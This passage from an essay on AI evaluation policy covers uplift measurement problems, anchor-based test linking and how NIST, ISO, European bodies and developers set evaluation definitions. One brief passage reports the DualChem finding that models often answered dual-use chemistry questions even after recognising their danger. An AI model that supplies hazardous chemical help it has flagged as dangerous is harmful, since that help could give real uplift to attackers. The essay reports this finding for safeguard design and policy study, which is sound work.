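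If a model is updated during a study, the effect on the result depends on which participants use which version. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI, 40% complete it with the original model, and 25% complete it after an update makes the model more cautious. If half of the AI group works before the update and half after it, the group's expected success rate is 32.5%. That is an uplift of 12.5 percentage points, although the true uplift was 20 points for the original model and 5 for the updated one. If the update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the comparison between the groups may still be sound, but it measures the effect of a changing product over a particular period.

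Comparison conditions change more slowly and are harder to fix. AI is now part of search engines and office software, so "the internet without AI" is a realistic alternative for fewer people each year. Evaluators can update the comparison to keep it realistic, but that changes the meaning of uplift. The invented figures below assume that each year's model helps a little more than the last.

| Year | Success with newest AI | Success without AI | Gain over no AI | Gain over last year's AI |
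|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 points | – |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 10 points |

If a developer has promised to add new safeguards once uplift reaches 15 points, the fixed comparison triggers them in the second year, but the moving comparison never does, even though by the third year people with the newest AI succeed two and a half times as often as people without AI. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem.

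The moving comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release its latest model, because the developer needs to know what the model adds to what people already have. A government deciding how well to protect its laboratories needs to know how much easier the dangerous work has become in total. A standard that requires only one of these figures will mislead either the developer or the government.

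People's skill at using AI also changes. Another practitioner expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps succeed after six months of learning to use it. A study repeated a year later with the same model, task and comparison could therefore find a larger uplift.

### Freezing the model and dating the definition

The most direct way to keep a model from changing during a study is to use a fixed version, which practitioners asked for in the interviews. They also wanted clear labels for the model and its settings, and suggested letting outsiders use sensitive versions in secure research environments so that developers wouldn't have to release them publicly.

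Freezing the model version keeps the intervention stable during a study, but participants still become more skilled with AI. The model may also be several generations old by the time the trial is published. Freezing therefore makes a result more trustworthy but not more current, and people deciding about the newest model have to trade one against the other. Freezing helps most in short studies, and in longer studies of how a known model affects people.

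A second remedy is to give each definition a version number or date, which evaluators change when they revise the definition. METR calls its current set of tasks Time Horizon 1.1, and ARC Prize labels its results by harness. A rule could refer to "a doubling of success on version 2 of the task, compared with the internet and no AI", so that later readers know which task and comparison apply.

Dating each version of a definition prevents people from mixing results by accident, but it also interrupts the series of comparable scores. If version 3 replaces version 2 with no overlap, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. Evaluators can avoid this by testing several models under both versions before they retire the old one. This costs more, but it also provides the data for a third remedy.

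### Linking an old scale to a new one

Keller and colleagues' list of open questions includes how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations. Educational testers often compare an old test with a new one by putting some of the same questions in both. These shared questions, called anchors, show how far apart the two scales are.

Suppose last year's best model has an ability of 2.2 on the old test's scale. The new test contains 20 anchor questions from the old test and many harder questions. The zero point of its scale is the average difficulty of the new questions. The best new model has an ability of 0.5 on that scale, which looks like a decline.

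The anchor questions have an average difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale and −1.0 on the new one. Because the questions are the same, the new scale's numbers must be 3.0 too low.

ability on old scale = ability on new scale + (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5

The new model is therefore 1.3 units better than last year's. On a question that last year's model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the new one has a 79% chance. This assumes the questions on both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply (a = 1). If they don't, the evaluator has to stretch or shrink the new scale as well as shift it.

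Suppose five of the anchors leaked into the new models' training data, so each of the five seems 4 units easier. The average difficulty of the anchors on the new scale falls from −1.0 to −2.0, and the correction rises from 3.0 to 4.0. The new model now appears to have a 91% chance of answering the same question correctly. It also appears to be 2.3 units better than the old one, but nearly half of that difference comes from the leak.

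An evaluator can catch this by checking the anchors one at a time. The 15 sound anchors each give a correction of about 3, while the 5 leaked ones give about 7, so it makes sense to remove the leaked ones. If all 20 had leaked equally, they would all give similar corrections and this check would miss the error. Keeping anchors secret is the best protection, though it stops outsiders from checking their quality.

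Linking also fails if all the new models answer every anchor correctly, because evaluators can then tell only that the anchors are easy for them, and the right correction could be almost any size. Anchors have to be hard enough for the new models and easy enough for the old ones, which is difficult when models improve quickly. Linking can't connect tests of different abilities either. Evaluators could use shared questions about biology facts to calculate a correction between a quiz and a laboratory planning test, but the result would be meaningless if models had improved much more at planning than at recall.

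Ho and colleagues link tests through shared models instead of shared questions. They fix the position of one benchmark, WinoGrande, and work out the rest from models that took several tests. This lets them use existing results, but it relies on a model being the same intervention each time, and many of the scores came from outside sources that didn't use the same harness for every model. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another at the same reasoning effort. With a = 1, that gap is equivalent to 3.7 units of ability, nearly three times the year's progress in the anchor example. If Astra took one test in each harness and served as the link between them, the benefit of memory would appear as a difference in how hard the tests are.

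An old model is the natural link between human uplift studies. A team testing a new model could add a third group that does the same task with a frozen version of the model from an earlier trial. Suppose 35% of people succeeded with the old model in the first trial, while in the second trial 42% succeed with the old model and 50% with the new one. The 7-point rise with the old model reflects changes in the participants or the setting, and the 8-point gap between the two models in the second trial is the new model's contribution.

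Such a design needs far more people than most uplift studies have. With 55 people in each group, roughly what the median study in the interviews had, the margin of error on those 8 points would be about ±19 points. Benchmarks are much easier to link, because evaluators can run an old model on a new test as long as someone has kept the model.

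## Who writes the definitions

Somebody has to maintain fixed model versions, dated tasks and secret anchor questions, and decide when a definition should change. Several organisations now write definitions for AI evaluation. They differ in whom they consult, how much of the work outsiders can see, and whether anyone has to follow the definitions.

Few of the documents that set definitions for AI evaluation are formal standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, uses the definition from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, which says that a standard is a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. NIST guidelines (an agency's advice), developers' thresholds (company policy) and benchmarks (tests that somebody built) don't meet that definition. Any of them can still work as a standard if enough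 people use it, or if a law requires auditors to follow widely recognised practice, as California's AB 1405 does.

### From a NIST draft to an international consensus

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. The draft has a glossary and three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and expects automated benchmarks to be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft says these benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

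The practices in the draft come from measurement research at NIST and elsewhere, and from the experience of NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, in evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards and can contact the developers directly. This experience is useful, but it probably doesn't show which steps are hardest for a small team with a public model and no contacts at the developer. NIST would have to learn that from the comments on the draft.

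Anyone could comment for free by emailing NIST in any format. NIST asked which practices were established, which were emerging, and which terms the whole field should use the same way. CAISI did not plan to publish the replies, though some respondents' letters are public, including those from the National Fair Housing Alliance's coalition and Princeton University. If a developer asked NIST to drop a practice and NIST agreed, outsiders comparing the draft with the final version would see the change but might never learn who requested it. NIST warned that the emails could be subject to disclosure, so a records request might make them public.

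The draft's ideas spread before the comment period ended. In December 2025, CAISI hosted members of the international network of government AI institutes in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. On 13 February 2026, more than six weeks before comments closed, NIST announced that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The network published its guide for newcomers in July. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2.

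NIST has some reason to exaggerate its influence, since the same announcement promises that CAISI will advocate for US interests. But if the claim is right, anyone who persuaded NIST to change the draft in March may also have needed to persuade nine other governments and institutes. People who want to influence a shared definition therefore can't safely wait for the formal consultation.

### What counts as uplift

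According to NIST's announcement, the public can comment on its draft on human uplift studies, SP 2400-801, from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is a month longer than the one for AI 800-2. The draft covers "SI-driven uplift", a term that could mislead people outside the US government. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in their official communications and in documents other than statutes. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, but in NIST's documents SI includes the chatbots that novices used in 2025.

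The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, so US law and US guidance now use different names for the same technology. NIST has had to adopt the new name even in documents meant to establish "a common language" for the field, such as its draft on attacks against machine learning systems (NIST, 2026), which calls AI agents "Agentic SI Systems". Someone searching for guidance on AI agents could easily miss the draft.

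The definition of uplift matters more than the name. If official guidance defined uplift as the difference in success between people with AI and people with only the internet, an evaluator would need two groups of participants. If the guidance instead allowed evaluators to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers, a benchmark would be enough. In the invented budgets for a small team, the human trial cost $78,000 and the benchmark $35,800, so more evaluators could afford to measure uplift under the broader definition. But benchmark results would be weaker evidence, because a novice may be unable to carry out the steps in a good answer.

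A government partner is already using the word in the second way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, produced it with CAISSI, NIST's renamed AI centre. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but the reported outcome is the models' own accuracy on the questions. About 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50%, and the best reached about 67%.

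DualChem also looks at whether models recognise questions that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Models often rated the seriousness of a question differently from experts, and usually answered even when they had recognised the danger. These findings are useful for designing safeguards, but finding out whether the answers help a novice would still take a human uplift study.

### Tests that outsiders can't read

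Scale keeps DualChem's questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but outsiders can still know the subject, the number of questions and the kind of score. The White House has disclosed much less about its framework for testing advanced models. It announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was final, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using them.

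Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the policy under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government responded with 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records reveal the framework only "very partly".

There are good reasons to hide test questions, and some details of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker. Hiding which outcome a test measures is harder to justify. A university team can write its own questions to measure the same outcome as the government, but only if it knows what that outcome is. Otherwise, neither the team nor anyone who relies on both results can tell whether the two agree.

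### The route through ISO

NIST has also tried to open up the formal standards process, where outsiders have usually found it hardest to take part. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. The project's two topics are testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and the documentation of models and datasets (NIST, 2025). Everything people submit on a zero draft becomes part of the public record, unlike the comments on AI 800-2.

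NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes how a NIST draft could become an international standard. NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft and takes comments again. It then submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, SC 42's members develop it through their normal procedure. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation, and it doesn't plan to maintain the document.

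The process is therefore most open at the start. A tenants' group could email NIST and get a sentence about discrimination into the zero draft. Two years later a committee could delete the sentence, and the group would need someone on the committee to defend it. Groups that want a larger role in drafting can apply to join NIST's AI consortium, which has a task group for this purpose. More than 280 organisations joined when NIST created the consortium in 2023, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. NIST planned to admit new members with relevant technical expertise on a first-come, first-served basis, which is simple but favours organisations that already follow NIST's announcements.

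Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 30 participating countries are the only voters, eight can block a draft that the other 22 support. This makes it easier to get a vague sentence approved than a specific pass mark. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 using the provider-neutral harness rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, so a committee that chose a particular AI benchmark could easily publish its choice after the benchmark had stopped being useful.

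NIST seems to have drawn the same conclusion. It does not want the zero draft to prescribe methods or technical details, because the field is "developing too rapidly." The draft would mainly define terms and describe how to choose an approach. In an earlier plan, which Lane quotes, NIST noted that relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement and that none had addressed the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

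### Four words with different consequences

General definitions can still affect who gets to evaluate. The outline gives working definitions of the four terms in TEVV, which the examples below apply to AI evaluation.

| Term | Working definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging, with numbers or descriptions, how far something meets documented criteria | Reading novices' transcripts to find out why the AI's help fell short |
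| Testing | Measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure | Counting how many novices reach a pass mark |
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its specification | Checking that a model refuses the requests its developer said it would refuse |
| Validation | Checking that a product suits its intended use | Checking that a tutoring service meets a school's needs |

Evaluation is the broadest of these, and testing is one way of doing it. Suppose a law requires developers to commission independent "testing" for biological uplift. A trial with a pass mark would clearly qualify. The Los Alamos team's observations of how people used ChatGPT might not, even though they suggested a possible safeguard. If the law said "evaluation", both could qualify, provided the observers documented their criteria and methods.

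Verification and validation also require information that some evaluators lack. An outsider can't verify a model against a specification that the developer keeps private, or validate a tutoring service without knowing what the school wants from it, but can still run tests on either. A definition that gave more weight to verification would favour evaluators with contracts or access to the company.

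NIST has not settled these terms. It collected comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. In 2026 it asked for views on the definitions of the same four terms in AI 200-2, its draft method for organisations to build their own tests, with comments due by 6 October. A third document, AI 800-2, has its own glossary. Repeated consultation may improve the definitions, but unless NIST reconciles the three documents, evaluators will be able to choose whichever definition suits them.

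### Europe's standards and the Code of Practice

The European committees CEN and CENELEC write standards that can have more legal force than ISO's. If the European Commission accepts one as a "harmonised standard" under the AI Act, developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. They may comply another way, but then have to prove that it is good enough.

The committees' membership matters because members write the text of a standard, although national bodies vote on the finished version. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half the members of the joint European committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. Companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems work. They can also treat the unpaid committee work as part of an employee's job, while a small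 charity has to give up other work to take part.

The price of the finished text can also keep people out. Standards bodies commonly fund themselves by selling their documents, so a small evaluator may have to buy several to find out which one applies. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The ruling doesn't cover ordinary ISO standards or reduce the cost of attending the meetings.

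For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU used a faster route. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in less than a year, after consulting developers, civil society groups and others. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act until harmonised standards are ready. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter asks signatories to make their evaluations scientifically rigorous, to elicit the model's capabilities properly and to give evaluation teams enough time and access. It largely leaves open which outcomes to measure.

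Appendix 3 also calls for independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer may go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and failed to find anyone qualified. The second exception makes the number of qualified evaluators legally important, because developers will be able to use it more often if few people can carry out a credible uplift study. Bringing in competent newcomers, for example through a shared task, would make the exception harder to use.

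Developers' own thresholds are the quickest definitions to write and change, because a company needs nobody else's agreement. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, it applied a threshold that OpenAI had written for its own model. An outside evaluator can disagree about whether a model reaches the threshold but has no say in setting it.

| Route | Who decides | How outsiders take part | Time | Force |
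|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | NIST | Free comments by email | 60 or 90 days for comments on the two evaluation drafts | Voluntary |
| Zero draft, then ISO/IEC | Countries, by vote | Comments to NIST, then through a national committee | About three years at ISO | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| European harmonised standard | National bodies, then the Commission | Through a national committee or a recognised European group | Usually years | Optional, but gives a presumption of compliance |
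| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | Consultation | Under a year | Binding only on signatories |
| Developer's threshold | The developer | At the developer's invitation | No fixed time | The developer's own promise, unless a law enforces it |

### Dividing the work

No route in the table is fast, open and binding at once. Some of NIST's projects deal with this by dividing the work, and they differ in who defines the outcome. Under the draft AI 200-2, the organisation running the evaluation defines it. That organisation knows its own needs but may choose a flattering measure. In the AITE programme, the data provider defines the outcome, though NIST decides which tasks to run. The provider can be an individual, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. In DualChem, a company and an agency define the outcome together, and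 a company that supplies AI developers has a commercial interest in what counts as a good or bad model.

One reasonable way to divide the work on a dangerous capability would be to give each group a separate role. A public body would maintain the vocabulary, the dated versions of each task and the anchor questions, because these cost money and no single team gains enough from them to pay for them alone. Developers would supply fixed versions of their models and the necessary access. Independent researchers and affected groups would propose the harms, and domain experts with no stake in the result would set the pass marks. Developers could comment on the pass marks, since they may know why one is impossible to measure, but not veto them.

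The weak point of this plan is the public body, because an agency's priorities change when the government does. NIST recently planned to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and the executive order renamed its whole subject. If one agency held the only maintained definitions, a new administration could drop a harm from all of them at once. It would be safer for several countries' institutes to keep copies of the tasks and for independent funders to support some tests that no government has chosen. That would cost more, and the copies could become inconsistent.

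### Testing the standard itself

People who write standards seldom check whether their standards work. Lane found very little research on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies. One reason is that people often treat publishing the standard as the goal. She proposes evaluating standards with the methods economists use to evaluate social programmes. These methods have a long record in other fields, but nobody has yet applied her approach to standards.

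The approach starts with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the standard is supposed to produce its benefits in five steps. Inputs such as experts' time go into activities such as meetings, which produce an output, the published standard. The output should lead to outcomes, chiefly that people adopt the standard, and these should serve a final goal such as safer systems. Lane warns that counting inputs, activities and outputs isn't enough to measure impact, since a committee can hold 50 meetings and publish a standard that nobody uses.

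Evaluators then need a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard. They can't observe it, so they estimate it from a comparison group. Comparing the years before and after publication is usually misleading, because many other things change in the meantime. Lane suggests several alternatives, including a "difference in differences":

effect = change where the standard applies − change where it doesn't

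This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Lane points out that firms or sectors that help write a standard may differ from those that don't. For example, they may already have been growing faster.

Lane also wants evaluators to ask for whom the standard worked and what should change. Adoption could be low because nobody had heard of the standard, because it was too complicated, or because it arrived too late, and each problem calls for a different remedy. The evaluators should be independent of the people who wrote the standard, and should involve both the people who will use it and those it will affect. At one point, though, Lane departs from this open-minded approach by writing that consensus-based standards "inevitably increase innovation", which is the sort of claim her method is meant to test.

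### Would a shared definition bring in more evaluators?

Lane's steps apply directly to access. For example, an institute might publish a laboratory task for uplift studies, with a pass mark and a comparison condition, hoping to attract new teams.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff time, and how many small or new teams the institute consulted |
| Activities | Trial runs of the task by teams that did not design it |
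| Output | The published task, scoring rule and comparison condition |
| Outcomes | Teams that start, finish and publish a study with it, especially their first |
| Goal | More harms competently tested, and decisions that use the results |

Lane lists purchases, downloads, citations and surveys as possible signs of adoption. Downloads alone would be a poor measure of access. If 500 people download the task and only three teams finish a study, the definition was probably not the main obstacle. The institute could learn more by asking the others why they stopped.

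Now suppose the task is for biology, and cybersecurity has nothing similar. Before the task is published, six teams a year run their first uplift study in biology and four do so in cybersecurity. Two years later, the figures are 15 and 9. Biology gained nine teams and cybersecurity gained five, so the difference in differences is four extra teams a year.

That assumes biology would also have gained five teams without the task. The two fields might instead have grown by the same proportion. Cybersecurity grew to 2.25 times its size, which would have taken biology from 6 teams to 13.5, so the task would account for only 1.5 extra teams. Data from several earlier years could show which assumption fits better, but with numbers this small, one new funder could produce the entire difference.

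A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. An institute could invite applications from teams that have never run an uplift study, then decide by lottery who gets the ready-made task, who gets a grant, who gets both and who gets neither. These invented figures show the share of teams in each group that finish a study within two years:

| | No grant | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made task | 10% | 30% |
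| Ready-made task | 15% | 50% |

In this example, the task adds 5 percentage points for teams without a grant and 20 points for teams with one. A funder would learn that a shared definition does little for people who can't afford to use it, but makes each grant much more effective. If the task added 20 points for both groups, the funder could help many teams just by publishing the task.

Such a trial would need far more teams than exist. With 50 teams in each group, it would have only about a 25% chance of detecting that the task helped more with a grant than without one. An 80% chance would require more than 900 teams. Paskov and colleagues found 53 people to approach who had run or were running uplift studies. The trial might be feasible for benchmarks, where newcomers are much easier to find.

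Cost is another limit. Lane mentions a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating the organisation that would run a national AI research resource, whose budget was $2.6 billion over six years, so evaluation would take a little over 1%. The same share of a $2 million task library would be about $23,000, less than the invented cost of one human uplift study. Most institutes would have to rely on existing records and interviews, which Lane accepts as worthwhile when a full evaluation isn't possible.

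The interviews should include people who tried to become evaluators and failed, since research on the barriers has mostly missed them. Funders know whose grant applications they rejected, and the maintainers of a task library could ask people who register for a task whether they finished it. Evaluators of the standard should also count the harms that teams test outside it. Access could improve by ten new teams while the range of harms tested shrinks, if the new teams all run the same task and older teams drop their own tests to run it too.

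Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the starting point later. NIST is accepting comments on its uplift draft until February, so there is still time to record which teams run uplift studies, which harms they test, what their comparison groups are allowed to use, and who has tried to start a study and given up.
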